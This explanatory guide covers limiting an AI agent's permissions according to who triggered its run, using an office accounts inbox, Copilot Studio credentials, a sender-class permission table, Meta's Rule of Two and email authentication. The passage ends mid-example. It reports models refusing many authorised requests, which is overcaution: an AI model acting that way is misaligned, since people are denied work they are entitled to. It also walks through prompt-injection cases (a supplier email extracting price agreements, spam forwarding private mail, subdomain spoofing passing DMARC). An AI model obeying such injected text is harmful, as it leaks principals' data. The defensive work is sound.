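# Limiting what an AI agent may do according to who triggered it

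## How an outside message starts an agent and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as opening files, searching a customer database or sending mail. Many agents start only when their owner types a request, but others start when an email arrives, a colleague posts in a chat channel or a website sends a web request. Anyone who can send such a message can start the agent with whatever access its owner gave it. One response is to limit the agent's permissions according to who triggered it, so that a run started by a stranger gets less access than one started by the owner.

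Accounts departments are a natural place for such agents. Microsoft, for example, describes an accounts payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and gathers missing information. This work begins with mail from other companies, so the agent has to handle messages from outsiders to be useful.

### A supplier's email

For example, the office manager of a small furniture company might set up an agent to handle the accounts inbox. The agent can read the company's shared files and send mail. A timber supplier writes to ask when the company will pay an invoice. When the message arrives, the mail system passes its text to the agent, along with the manager's instruction to help with supplier queries. The agent finds the invoice in the shared files, sees that payment is due on Friday and replies with the date, all while the manager is out of the office.

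The arriving email is the trigger, the event that starts the agent's work. A run is everything from the trigger to the agent's last action. The manager and the company are the agent's principals, the people or organisations it works for and whose instructions it should follow. The supplier is an outsider, a term for anyone who can send the agent a message but is not its principal. An outsider may be honest and well known to the company. The reply is a consequential action, one that sends information to someone or changes something outside the run. Looking up the invoice is not a consequential action, but anything the agent reads in the files can leave the company in its next email.

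Suppose the email has a second paragraph asking for copies of the company's price agreements with its other timber suppliers, "for reconciliation". If the agent attaches them, the email has worked as a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow whoever wrote the text instead of its principal. A polite request in ordinary English may be enough, since the manager told the agent to help with supplier queries and this looks like one. The email doesn't need the concealment that descriptions of prompt injection often involve, such as white lettering on a white page. The section on unknown senders describes an attack that researchers carried out on a replica customer-service agent.

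The same paragraph is less dangerous in a run that the manager starts. Suppose she asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail, and it reads the supplier's email along the way. The agent might still fall for the request, but sending price agreements to a supplier is plainly not part of what she asked for. Software that compares actions with requests might catch the mismatch, and so might the manager when she reads the summary. In the run that the supplier started, the only specific request is the supplier's own, and the manager's general instruction arguably covers it. The supplier also chooses when the run starts, whereas someone who hides text in a document has to wait for a principal to point the agent at it. The supplier can try again with different wording for as long as the inbox accepts the mail.

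An agent on the accounts inbox acts when a supplier asks it to, even though its user is the manager. People often say that AI systems are tools because they act only when their user asks, but this assumes that whoever makes the request is the user. The idea goes back to a 2012 critique of a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which distinguished tools from agents by what happens after the system works out the best action. A tool displays the action, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. The accounts agent is not a tool by this test either, because it sends its reply without first showing it to the manager.

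### Three ways an action can originate

What the manager would want to know about any email the agent sent is whether anybody at the company decided to send it. Human origination is the property an action has when a principal decided on it, by asking for it or by approving it. Between an action with that property and one without it lies a large middle ground, where a principal gave permission in advance for a whole class of actions before any particular message arrived. Such advance permission is a standing instruction. This leaves three cases to tell apart:

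- A principal asked for the action or approved it. The manager types a request to send the supplier the payment date, or the agent shows her a draft reply and she agrees to it.
- A principal gave a standing instruction that covers the action. The manager wrote last month that when a supplier asks about an invoice on file, the agent should reply with the due date.
- An outsider set the action off and no principal decided on it. The agent sends the price agreements because the email asked for them.

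The following sections use human origination as a working measure of who was in charge when an action happened, though it is not an established standard. It applies to single actions rather than whole runs, because an agent can answer the supplier's question under a standing instruction and, in the same email, attach a file that nobody at the company chose to send. It does not measure harm, since a manager can ask for something foolish, and an action that only an outsider wanted may be harmless, such as sending a note to confirm that the email arrived.

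Standing instructions are harder to classify because some specify much more of the action than others. "Reply with the due date of the invoice the supplier names" fixes the content of the reply and, more or less, its recipient. "Help with supplier queries" fixes neither, so the supplier does most of the deciding, and the manager arguably hasn't decided on each reply just by writing that sentence. A reasonable check is whether the principal, reading the instruction before any mail came in, could have described the action it would lead to. A reply giving the payment date passes this check, but one giving the price agreements does not, even though an agent could interpret the wording to allow it. If an instruction is broad enough to cover anything an outsider might request, the action effectively falls under the third case.

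### What happens in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, is an example of how a commercial platform handles permissions when an outside event starts a run. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker. *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, Microsoft's online workshop for beginners, teaches makers to create a trigger that fires when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. This setup is nearly the same as the furniture company's.

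Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes the steps. When an event trigger detects an event, it sends the agent a payload, which is a plain-text or structured message with information about the event. The maker can add instructions to the payload and can also write general instructions for the agent. Based on both, the agent picks one or more of the actions the maker has defined. The default instruction can be minimal, such as "Use content from Body" for a trigger that watches a database table. If a maker set up an email trigger the same way, the agent would receive the sender's words and an instruction to use them in a single message.

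Microsoft adds that an agent acts only on its author's design and instructions and does not make up new actions on the spot. This limits which actions the agent can take, so an agent without a tool for deleting files cannot delete any. The agent still chooses among its available actions and fills in the details using the information it has, which here includes the email. If the maker supplied an action for sending mail and left the recipient and attachments open, the supplier's text can influence both. Makers can set an input themselves when its value never changes, and a fixed recipient would prevent whoever wrote the email from influencing where the agent sends mail.

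Most actions also need credentials, the login the agent uses to reach a file store or mail system. According to the May 2026 version of the overview, event triggers could use only the maker's credentials, and an agent meant to run unattended needed them for every action that required a login. Otherwise the agent would stop and ask a user to log in, and there may be no user present when an email starts the run. The furniture company's agent would therefore read files with the office manager's credentials. If her connection to the file store gives access to the payroll folder as well as the invoices, the agent can read both, and the supplier's email can reach both indirectly through the agent.

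Microsoft warns makers about this before they publish an agent with event triggers. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, which gave the same maker-only rule in June 2026, explains that people using the agent might reach data and systems they are not authorised to access. An email trigger exposes the maker's access to a much wider group than the agent's users, because anyone who can write to the inbox can start the agent. Microsoft recommends that makers narrow the conditions under which a trigger fires and test what information passes through it. Microsoft's *Data policy example* shows that administrators can also stop makers from adding event triggers at all, for instance to prevent data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. That would stop the agent from acting on the supplier's second paragraph, but it would also stop it from answering the first.

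### End-user credentials and the block on maker credentials

Microsoft has been planning to let triggers run on the credentials of an agent's users instead of its maker's. D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, gave 2 June 2025 as the date of general availability, with each user supplying their own credentials to a shared agent. In Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, triggers could still use only the maker's credentials. A later Microsoft notice, which the IT company itelio republished, announced a public preview for 30 July 2026, in which a maker can share an agent with colleagues and its triggers run in the background on each colleague's behalf. Triggers that makers had already built on Power Automate, Microsoft's older workflow service, were to keep working as before, so they would still use their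 makers' logins.

Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), the roadmap entry for this sharing feature, listed it as "in development" in August 2026, with a preview that month and general availability in January 2027. On that timetable, the feature is still in preview in December 2026.

The second change is a switch that lets administrators forbid maker credentials. Microsoft has had it in preview since 3 September 2025 and scheduled general availability for August 2026; a notice that itelio republished narrowed the date to 25 August. When the switch is on, an agent's tools can authenticate only with end-user credentials. It is off by default, and administrators turn it on for particular environments, the separate workspaces where an organisation builds its agents. One reason to block maker credentials, according to Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided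 credentials for authentication* (2026), is to prevent unauthorised access to systems that the maker's login can reach. Microsoft cautions that scheduled dates can change, so administrators should check that the switch is in the admin center before relying on it. A related control, which itelio listed for preview on 24 July 2026, stops makers from sharing agents that rely on their own credentials in unsafe ways.

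Turning the switch on would probably disable an unattended agent of the older type, because its actions need the maker's login. Without that login, the agent would have to ask a user for one, and no user is present during the run. An organisation worried about outsiders may want this result, but the agent would fail for lack of a login, regardless of who sent the email.

More recently, Microsoft has added the option of giving an agent its own account. Moore (2026) announced these accounts in October in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, along with triggers in the newer software that runs Copilot Studio agents. By November, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* listed three arrangements for administrators to distinguish: an agent with its own identity in the company directory, an agent acting on behalf of a user, and an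 agent with a full user account, which can take part in Teams and Outlook with its own permissions. Giving an agent its own identity can also make it easier to contact. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that these identities, then in preview, give each agent a mailbox to which users can send email and files.

### Why none of these credentials belongs to the sender

If the furniture company's agent runs on maker credentials, it can open whatever the office manager's connections can open. If it runs on end-user credentials, it gets the access of the clerk who enables it, so it can't open payroll if the clerk can't. This is better because it reduces the damage that any email can do, and the clerk has at least chosen to have an agent working on their behalf. If the agent had its own account, its access could be narrower still, limited to the invoice folder.

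In all three arrangements, though, the agent has the same access whether the message comes from the manager, the timber supplier or a stranger who guessed the address. Someone chose that access while setting up the agent, before the email existed. Changing the credentials changes whose authority the agent uses, but it doesn't make the owner of that authority any more likely to have decided what the agent does with it. If the clerk's login can reach the price agreements, the supplier can still extract them through the second paragraph of the email, and neither the clerk nor the manager will have decided on that.

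The run receives the sender's name and address only as data in the payload, and the sender supplied both. A maker can set the trigger to fire only for mail from a particular address, but any run that starts still has full access. To give the supplier's run less access than the manager's, software outside the model has to act before the agent starts work. It has to read the sender's address, check that it is genuine (for email, with SPF, DKIM and DMARC), and then choose which files and tools the agent gets for that run.

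## Setting permissions for each class of sender

The office manager has to settle these choices before any mail arrives, since nobody may be there to make them when it does. She can't write a policy for every address in the world, so she sorts senders into classes. A sender class is a group of senders who get the same permissions, defined by who they are and how well the mail system verified them. Setting the permissions takes five steps:

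1. List every tool the agent has, including any that came with the platform. If one tool can read, send and delete mail, count it as three.
2. Sort the tools by the harm that misuse could do. The manager can throw away a bad draft, but she can't call back an email, and a payment may be gone for good.
3. Define the sender classes. A small office probably needs about five.
4. Set the most that each class may use, starting from nothing and adding what its ordinary business requires.
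5. Choose what happens when a check gives no answer, for instance because a lookup timed out.

Checks that give no answer are easy to overlook. If the agent keeps full permissions when a check times out, an attacker can get those permissions by causing a timeout. It is safer to hold the message, retry the check and treat the sender as unverified if there is still no answer, although this will sometimes delay legitimate mail.

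### The intersection rule

A run may use only the tools in D ∩ C, where D is the set of tools that the deployer granted to the agent and C is the set that the sender's class allows. The deployer is whoever set the agent up, here the office manager.

A sender's class can only remove tools from the set the agent already has. If the manager never connected the agent to the bank, it can't pay anyone, even when she asks it to. If she did connect it, a supplier's email still can't start a payment, because the supplier's class doesn't include the payment tool.

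Both the deployer's policy and the user's own rights must limit what an agent does. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that a user may ask for something the deployer's policy prohibits, and that a deployer may give an agent tools which a particular user has no right to use. For agents that pass messages to each other, *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the ability to deliver a message from the authority to approve an action and from access to the tool that carries it out. An open inbox should let anyone deliver a message without also letting them approve actions or use tools.

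Some agent software already works roughly this way. OpenClaw, an open-source system that connects agents to chat channels, can restrict tools according to who made the current request, in addition to controlling who may use the channel. Moltis, another agent system, by default denies every tool to people who write through Telegram or Slack, except in an operator's direct chat. An exception for one sender takes effect only after an administrator changes a setting for the whole account, which lets the other policies decide which tools are available.

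### The confused deputy and Biba's integrity levels

The intersection rule addresses a problem much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, although the user did not.

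According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. The accounts agent has the same problem when it uses the manager's login to fetch the price agreements named in the supplier's email.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises the token's holder to use it. Users would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file unless they had one themselves. The intersection rule is cruder, because limiting Tymshare's compiler to what each user could do alone would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Likewise, the timber supplier has no login to the furniture company's files but still needs an answer from them. A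 sender class's permissions therefore have to be what the deployer is willing to let such a sender trigger, such as a search of the sender's own invoices, rather than just what the sender could do without the agent.

The second root of sender classes is a model of data integrity by Kenneth Biba, which appeared in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level. A program's level depends on how far people trust its user not to commit sabotage, while a file's level depends on how much sabotaging the file could damage national security. Of the three policies he proposed, only strict integrity had much lasting influence, according to the computer scientist Bill Young, in *Modeling Integrity*. If i(s) is the level of a program s and i(o) is the level of a file o, the policy has these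 rules:

- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), so a program never takes in data from below its own level.
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s), so a program never alters data above its own level.
- A program s₁ may call on another program s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

Biba's rule about one program calling another fits an email that starts an agent. A stranger's message could start a run only at the stranger's own level or below, not at the manager's. Sender classes do essentially the same thing. Biba also described a policy under which a program's level falls when it reads lower-level data, an idea that returns in the section on outsiders' text inside a trusted sender's request.

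Biba's rules don't prevent leaks, though. They let a low-level program read a high-level file, because reading a file doesn't corrupt it. A run triggered by a stranger could read every price agreement without breaking the strict integrity policy, so the manager needs separate limits on what each class can read.

### A permission table for an office inbox

The furniture company could set up its inbox as follows. "With approval" means the agent prepares the action and a principal must agree before it happens.

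| Sender class | Read private mail and files | Draft | Reply to sender | Write to others | Pay or delete | Save to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With approval | Yes |
| Verified approved partner | Only that partner's own | Yes | Under a specific standing instruction, otherwise with approval | With approval | No | With approval |
| Known address that failed verification | No | Yes, with a warning | No | No | No | No |
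| Verified stranger | No | Yes | Fixed acknowledgement only | No | No | No |
| Unverified stranger | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The timber supplier is a verified approved partner if it is on the company's allowlist and its email passes the checks. The agent can look up the supplier's invoice and send the payment date, because the manager's standing instruction covers that reply. It can't open the price agreements with other suppliers, whatever the supplier writes. This restriction only works if the file search itself filters by partner, because otherwise it depends on the model following an instruction to open only that partner's own files.

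A known address that fails verification gets fewer permissions than a verified stranger. Someone could be impersonating the timber supplier to change its bank details, and the familiar name makes the manager more likely to agree. The message could also be genuine, since honest mail sometimes fails the checks. The agent therefore drafts a reply using only the message itself and warns the manager, who can phone the supplier on a number she already has. Her own email gets the same treatment if it fails verification, which is inconvenient for her but stops others from getting her permissions by writing her name at the top of a message.

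Verification shows which domain a stranger's mail came from, but not what the stranger intends. The agent replies to a verified stranger with an acknowledgement that the manager wrote in advance, so the stranger affects only when it is sent. The agent does nothing with mail from an unverified stranger, which stays in the inbox for a person to read.

Payments and deletions need approval even when the request comes from a principal, because someone who has broken into the manager's mailbox would pass every check on the sender. The agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps between runs, also needs care. If a stranger's email could add a note today, the agent might read it tomorrow in a run that the manager started and that has all of her permissions.

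The table has thirty cells, and the manager should avoid adding many more. Hardy recalled that Tymshare's rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen logical "ands" and "ors", and that each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit which dangerous abilities an agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) lists three properties: [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must validate what the agent does. The rule is partly modelled on a 2019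 Chromium browser guideline, quoted by Willison, under which programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's example is an email agent that receives a spam message telling it to collect the user's private mail and forward it to an attacker. Removing any one property breaks the attack:

- In the [BC] configuration, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model.
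- In the [AC] configuration, the agent reads any mail but has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- In the [AB] configuration, the agent reads any mail and has private data, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

In the office table, the principal's row is a [BC] configuration, and the verified stranger's row is close to [AC], with the ability to act limited to one fixed message. The approved partner's row has all three properties to some degree, rather than only [BC], because a partner's mail is still an untrustworthy input. The timber supplier is genuine, verified and on the allowlist, yet it asks for the price agreements. Under Meta's rule, the reply therefore needs a person's approval or another reliable check. A template that ordinary code fills in with the due date might qualify,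 but free text from the model would not.

Meta says that following the rule isn't enough to make an agent secure. The rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. A design that follows it can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also expects difficulty with background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers suppliers while the manager is out is one such process.

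The most useful criticism came from Simon Willison, a software developer whose "lethal trifecta" partly inspired the rule. The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's version because "change state" also covers damage other than theft. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data, and an exception for that pair would complicate the rule.

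One of Meta's authors replied in a Hacker News discussion (copied on the site frontpage) that [B] covers every sensitive system and not only private data, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter much for security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk", and the author described the rule as a minimum bar. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the manager to decide which systems are sensitive. The company's inbox surely is one, so a run triggered by a stranger would already have [B] if it could delete mail, even without reading any. The agent's memory may be another. A security blog's comment on the rule, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raised the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, which would matter for agents that keep notes.

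### Enforcement in code and judgement by the model

The manager could paste the permission table into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or have software outside the model check every tool call against the table and refuse any it doesn't permit. Research from 2025 and 2026 strongly supports checking in code, although the model's judgement still affects how useful the agent is.

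*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) examined four related open-source agent systems, including OpenClaw. None gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender may do. In the version of OpenClaw it traced, the software reserved some tools for the owner, a coarser control than the per-sender setting described in OpenClaw's documentation. Otherwise, the model had to decide whose requests to carry out.

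To see how well models make such decisions, Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of scenarios. The request in each pair is the same and only one fact about authority changes, so the model should act in one half and refuse in the other. In one pair, for example, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a named person. A label above the memo gives its author either as a verified colleague or as an outsider whose identity the system could not verify. The model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so always refusing scores zero. Averaged over ten models, the results were:

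| What the agent had | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Labels on sources and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, with code blocking every unauthorised call | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Giving the models this information prevented most unauthorised actions but hardly changed how many authorised requests they completed. The models often refused because the material seemed sensitive, even when the person asking had permission to use it. Blocking calls in code removes the remaining unauthorised actions, but it can't make a model carry out a request it wrongly refuses.

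The averages also hide large differences between models. With full information, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. If the furniture company relied on the model's judgement, switching models could change who has access to its files. These tests date from April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. In all of them, a verified user asks the agent for something, so they don't directly measure runs that a stranger starts.

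The row with blocking in code is calculated from the test records, because Siu and colleagues did not build the check. For two of their three kinds of scenario, the check would be a simple lookup in a list of permissions. For scenarios like the memo, the software would have to track which piece of text caused the call, which is much harder. Most of the office table needs only lookups, because the software determines the sender's class before the run starts.

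*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) does include a check, which runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway verifies a signature on each user's message, links later tool calls to that user and looks up the user's role (owner, member, guest or system). By default, it refuses any tool the policy doesn't mention. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on incidents from the Agents of Chaos study (see the section on chat and webhook senders). Without the gateway, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models with full results. No attack succeeded when the gateway was in place. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate first-time payment.

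The attacks attempted actions that Kodathala's own policy forbade, so the perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. The gateway doesn't stop someone from misusing a tool that their role allows. Kodathala also found that when two agent systems kept their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never went through the gateway. MITRE's 1977 report required a security monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and provably enforce its policy. Leaving built-in tools switched on violates the first requirement. A model that polices itself violates the second, because anyone whose text it reads can tamper with it.

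A stranger can also keep trying different attacks. Willison's newsletter describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a smart-home example in which only the owner may open the front door. They took the owner's harmless request to read messages and attached a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack remained practical even against a model specially trained to resist injection. Their system applies fixed policies outside the model to allow a call, block it or ask the user, and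 no attack in their benchmarks got past it.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose that an agent should be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They work for a company that sells a related product, but the proposal's merit doesn't depend on that. They found that three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no built-in confinement of this kind, so developers have to add it.

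The manager can check her table by the same standard, imagining that the sender of each message writes the model's output. At worst, the timber supplier would then see its own records and receive a payment date it could have asked for anyway. If the worst case for a row is unacceptable, she should remove permissions from that row rather than add warnings to the instructions. Telling the model what the current sender may do is still worthwhile. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, this information raised the share of authorised requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed from 32% to 60%.

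### Fixed classes and risk scores

Some researchers think permissions set in advance are the wrong approach for agents. An agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to search for password-reset links, and a fixed permission allows both. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose scoring each action when the agent attempts it. The score is T/R, where T is trust in the agent's information multiplied by trust in its intentions, and R is the damage the action could do. The action goes ahead if its score reaches an upper threshold and is blocked if its score is below a lower one. A person decides on anything in between.

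To argue that static permissions fail, Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt something forbidden. This proof doesn't count against the office table, because a gateway only compares each call with a list as the call arrives and doesn't need to predict what the agent will attempt. The email example does show a weakness in the table, which can't prevent harm that comes from using permitted tools in an unexpected way.

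Scores have their own difficulties, starting with who or what assigns them. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model works out which tools a request needs and gives the request the same risk score as the riskiest tool. One example combines a firewall change, with a risk of 9.5 out of 10, and a backup restoration, with a risk of 7. The combined plan scores 9.5, above the example's threshold of 8, so a human analyst has to review it. The system also sends a request to a person when the model is too uncertain. This approach is sensible for an emergency that staff are handling, but it means a language model is again deciding what is dangerous.

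*RATION* (2026) gives the model a smaller role, which is to sort each request into a task category and extract any limits the request contains. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and keeps running totals, so it can enforce a limit of $200 per transfer or three emails in all. The office table would benefit from running totals, because nothing in it stops a partner from collecting information through hundreds of small, permitted questions. Surapani and colleagues count the lack of limits on accumulated actions among the main gaps in current systems.

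Setting permissions from the request creates a serious problem when an outsider starts the run. *RATION* takes limits from the user's request, and *Progent* (2025), which also checks tool calls against a policy, can have a model set the permissions for each tool in the same way. This makes sense when the manager is asking, because her request shows what she wants. But when the supplier's email starts the run, the email is the request, so the software would be basing the supplier's permissions on the supplier's own words. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out a related weakness in *Progent*, which can update its policy during a run. If a tool returns text containing an attack, the update may loosen the restrictions. Writing the policies by hand avoids this, but people make mistakes in them.

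The two approaches work together if the sender's class sets the upper limit and a risk score can only lower it. The software could then hold the timber supplier's twentieth question of the day for the manager, even though the table would allow an answer. A low risk score should never permit anything the table forbids, because sending a document to a familiar supplier is routine in most offices and would probably score low whether or not anyone at the company had decided to send it.

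## Checking an email's sender with SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Every row of the office table depends on knowing where a message came from. If the manager lets the timber supplier ask about its own invoices, anyone who can pass for the supplier gets the same permission. Basic email can't detect such impersonation, so domain owners and mail servers use three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to tie a message to a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign.

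### The From line and the envelope sender

An email names its sender in two places, and the two addresses can differ. The sending server gives the first, called the envelope sender, in a MAIL FROM command when it hands the message over. Mail servers send failure notices to this address when they can't deliver the message. The second address is in the From line, which is part of the message itself and is what people see in their mail program.

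The two addresses often differ for good reasons. If the timber supplier hires a newsletter company, that company may put its own address on the envelope so that it receives the failure notices, and leave the supplier's address in the From line. Mailing lists usually replace the envelope sender too.

A forger can choose the addresses in both the envelope and the From line. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (2014), a standard from the IETF, the main body that sets technical standards for the internet, notes that any computer sending mail can use any domain name in either place. RFC 5321 defines the envelope and RFC 5322 defines the From line. An RFC is a numbered document in the series that includes the IETF's standards. The IETF is revising both RFCs, and a companion to the revisions, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and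 Murchison, 2026), was still awaiting publication in November.

Archebelle-Smith, in *Email authentication*, a post for the mail provider Fastmail, argues that forgery matters more once AI assistants act on mail, because an assistant may act on a message without noticing the odd domain or implausibly urgent request that a careful person might catch. The accounts agent faces this risk when the manager is out.

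### SPF

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it. The owner publishes the list as a line of text in the DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. The standard, RFC 7208, gives this example:

```
v=spf1 +mx a:colo.example.com/28 -all
```

After the version number, `+mx` permits the servers that receive the domain's mail. The next term permits the block of 16 network addresses that includes colo.example.com, and `-all` rejects every other server.

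The check has three steps:

1. The receiving server notes the network address of the server that is connecting to it, along with the domain of the envelope sender.
2. It fetches that domain's SPF record from the DNS.
3. It compares the network address with each term in turn and reports the result for the first one that matches.

A "pass" means the domain's owner authorises this server to send mail with this envelope domain, and a "fail" means the owner does not. A "softfail" means the owner says the server is probably not authorised, and "neutral" means the owner takes no position. If there is no record, the result is "none". The other two results report a temporary error and a permanent error.

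SPF doesn't check the From line. A forger can register a domain, publish an SPF record for it and use it on the envelope, and the message will pass even with the timber supplier's address in the From line. Even when the domains match, SPF passes mail from any network the domain's owner has authorised. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, warn that many owners have published extremely broad records, and advise them to review which networks they have authorised.

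### DKIM

DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, uses a digital signature. The domain owner creates a pair of keys, keeps one private for signing and publishes the other in the DNS so that anyone can check the signatures. A domain can have several keys, each with a name called a selector. For example, the public key for the selector "google" at example.com is at google._domainkey.example.com.

To sign a message, the sending server computes a hash of the body, a short string that would almost certainly change if the body changed. It then signs the hash together with chosen header lines, such as From and Date, and adds a DKIM-Signature header. In that header, `d` is the signing domain, `s` the selector, `h` the list of signed header lines, `bh` the body hash and `b` the signature.

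The receiving server reads `d` and `s`, fetches the public key, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both checks pass, somebody with access to that domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature must cover the From line but may leave out others. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) gives the example of an unsigned Subject line, which somebody could alter without breaking the signature. An agent that reads the subject could then read text the signer never approved, so a receiving server can be set to reject such a signature.

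A DKIM signature means that the signing domain claims some responsibility for the message, which is separate from who the message's apparent author is (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, RFC 6376). Any domain can sign any message, so a forger can add a valid signature from their own domain. Explanations of DKIM often overstate what it proves. For example, the summary of a guide from NYU ITP, a graduate programme at New York University, says that DKIM verifies who wrote the email.

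### The DMARC rule

SPF and DKIM each verify a domain, but neither requires that domain to match the one in the From line. DMARC adds that requirement. To use DMARC, a domain owner publishes a policy record at a DNS name that starts with "_dmarc", such as _dmarc.example.com.

Let F be the domain in the From line. A message passes DMARC if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- A DMARC policy record applies to F, either at F itself or at a domain above it.
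- SPF passes for an envelope domain that is aligned with F, or at least one valid DKIM signature comes from a domain that is aligned with F.

One aligned pass is therefore enough, and it doesn't matter if the other check fails.

Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that they have the same organisational domain, which is roughly the name an organisation registered. For example, news.example.com and billing.example.com are in relaxed alignment because both belong under example.com, but neither is aligned with example.net. The domain owner chooses which form applies, and Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

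Relaxed alignment extends trust to every subdomain. An attacker who gains control of the DNS entries for one of the supplier's forgotten subdomains can publish an SPF record there and send a message with that subdomain as the envelope sender's domain and the supplier's main domain in the From line. The message will pass DMARC.

The policy record also contains the owner's preference for how other servers treat mail that fails. `p=reject` means the owner considers a failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid, `p=quarantine` means the owner considers the message suspicious, and `p=none` means the owner expresses no preference. The policy doesn't affect whether a message passes, so mail from a domain with `p=none` still gets a pass or a fail. The similar-looking result `dmarc=none` means that no policy record exists and the check didn't apply.

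Receiving servers don't have to follow the domain owner's preference. The standard forbids them to reject a message solely because of a `p=reject` policy, since genuine mail sometimes fails DMARC, for reasons the next section covers. Some mail that fails will therefore reach the inbox, so the agent's software has to read the DMARC result rather than assume that a delivered message is genuine.

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the new DMARC standard came out on 20 May 2026 in three documents: RFC 9989 for the core protocol, and RFC 9990 and RFC 9991 for its reports. RFC 9989 replaces RFC 7489, which many guides still cite, and puts DMARC on the IETF's formal standards track for the first time. The pass rule still uses SPF, DKIM and alignment. According to Herr and Levine, the working group had a "lively discussion" about dropping SPF from the rule but did not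 reach consensus.

The main technical change in RFC 9989 is how a server finds the organisational domain. Older software uses the Public Suffix List, a shared list of endings such as .com and .co.uk under which separate owners register names. Newer software starts with the full domain and removes one part at a time from the left, checking each name for a DMARC record. It normally chooses the shortest name with a record, unless a record marks the boundary. The two methods may occasionally produce different results about which domains are aligned, so a mail provider should be able to tell the manager which one it uses.

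### A genuine message and a forged one

The receiving server records what it found in a header called Authentication-Results, whose format Kucherawy defines in RFC 8601. Suppose the furniture company's domain is furniture.example and the timber supplier's is northwood.example. The supplier writes to ask about an invoice, and the message reaches the agent's software with these headers:

```
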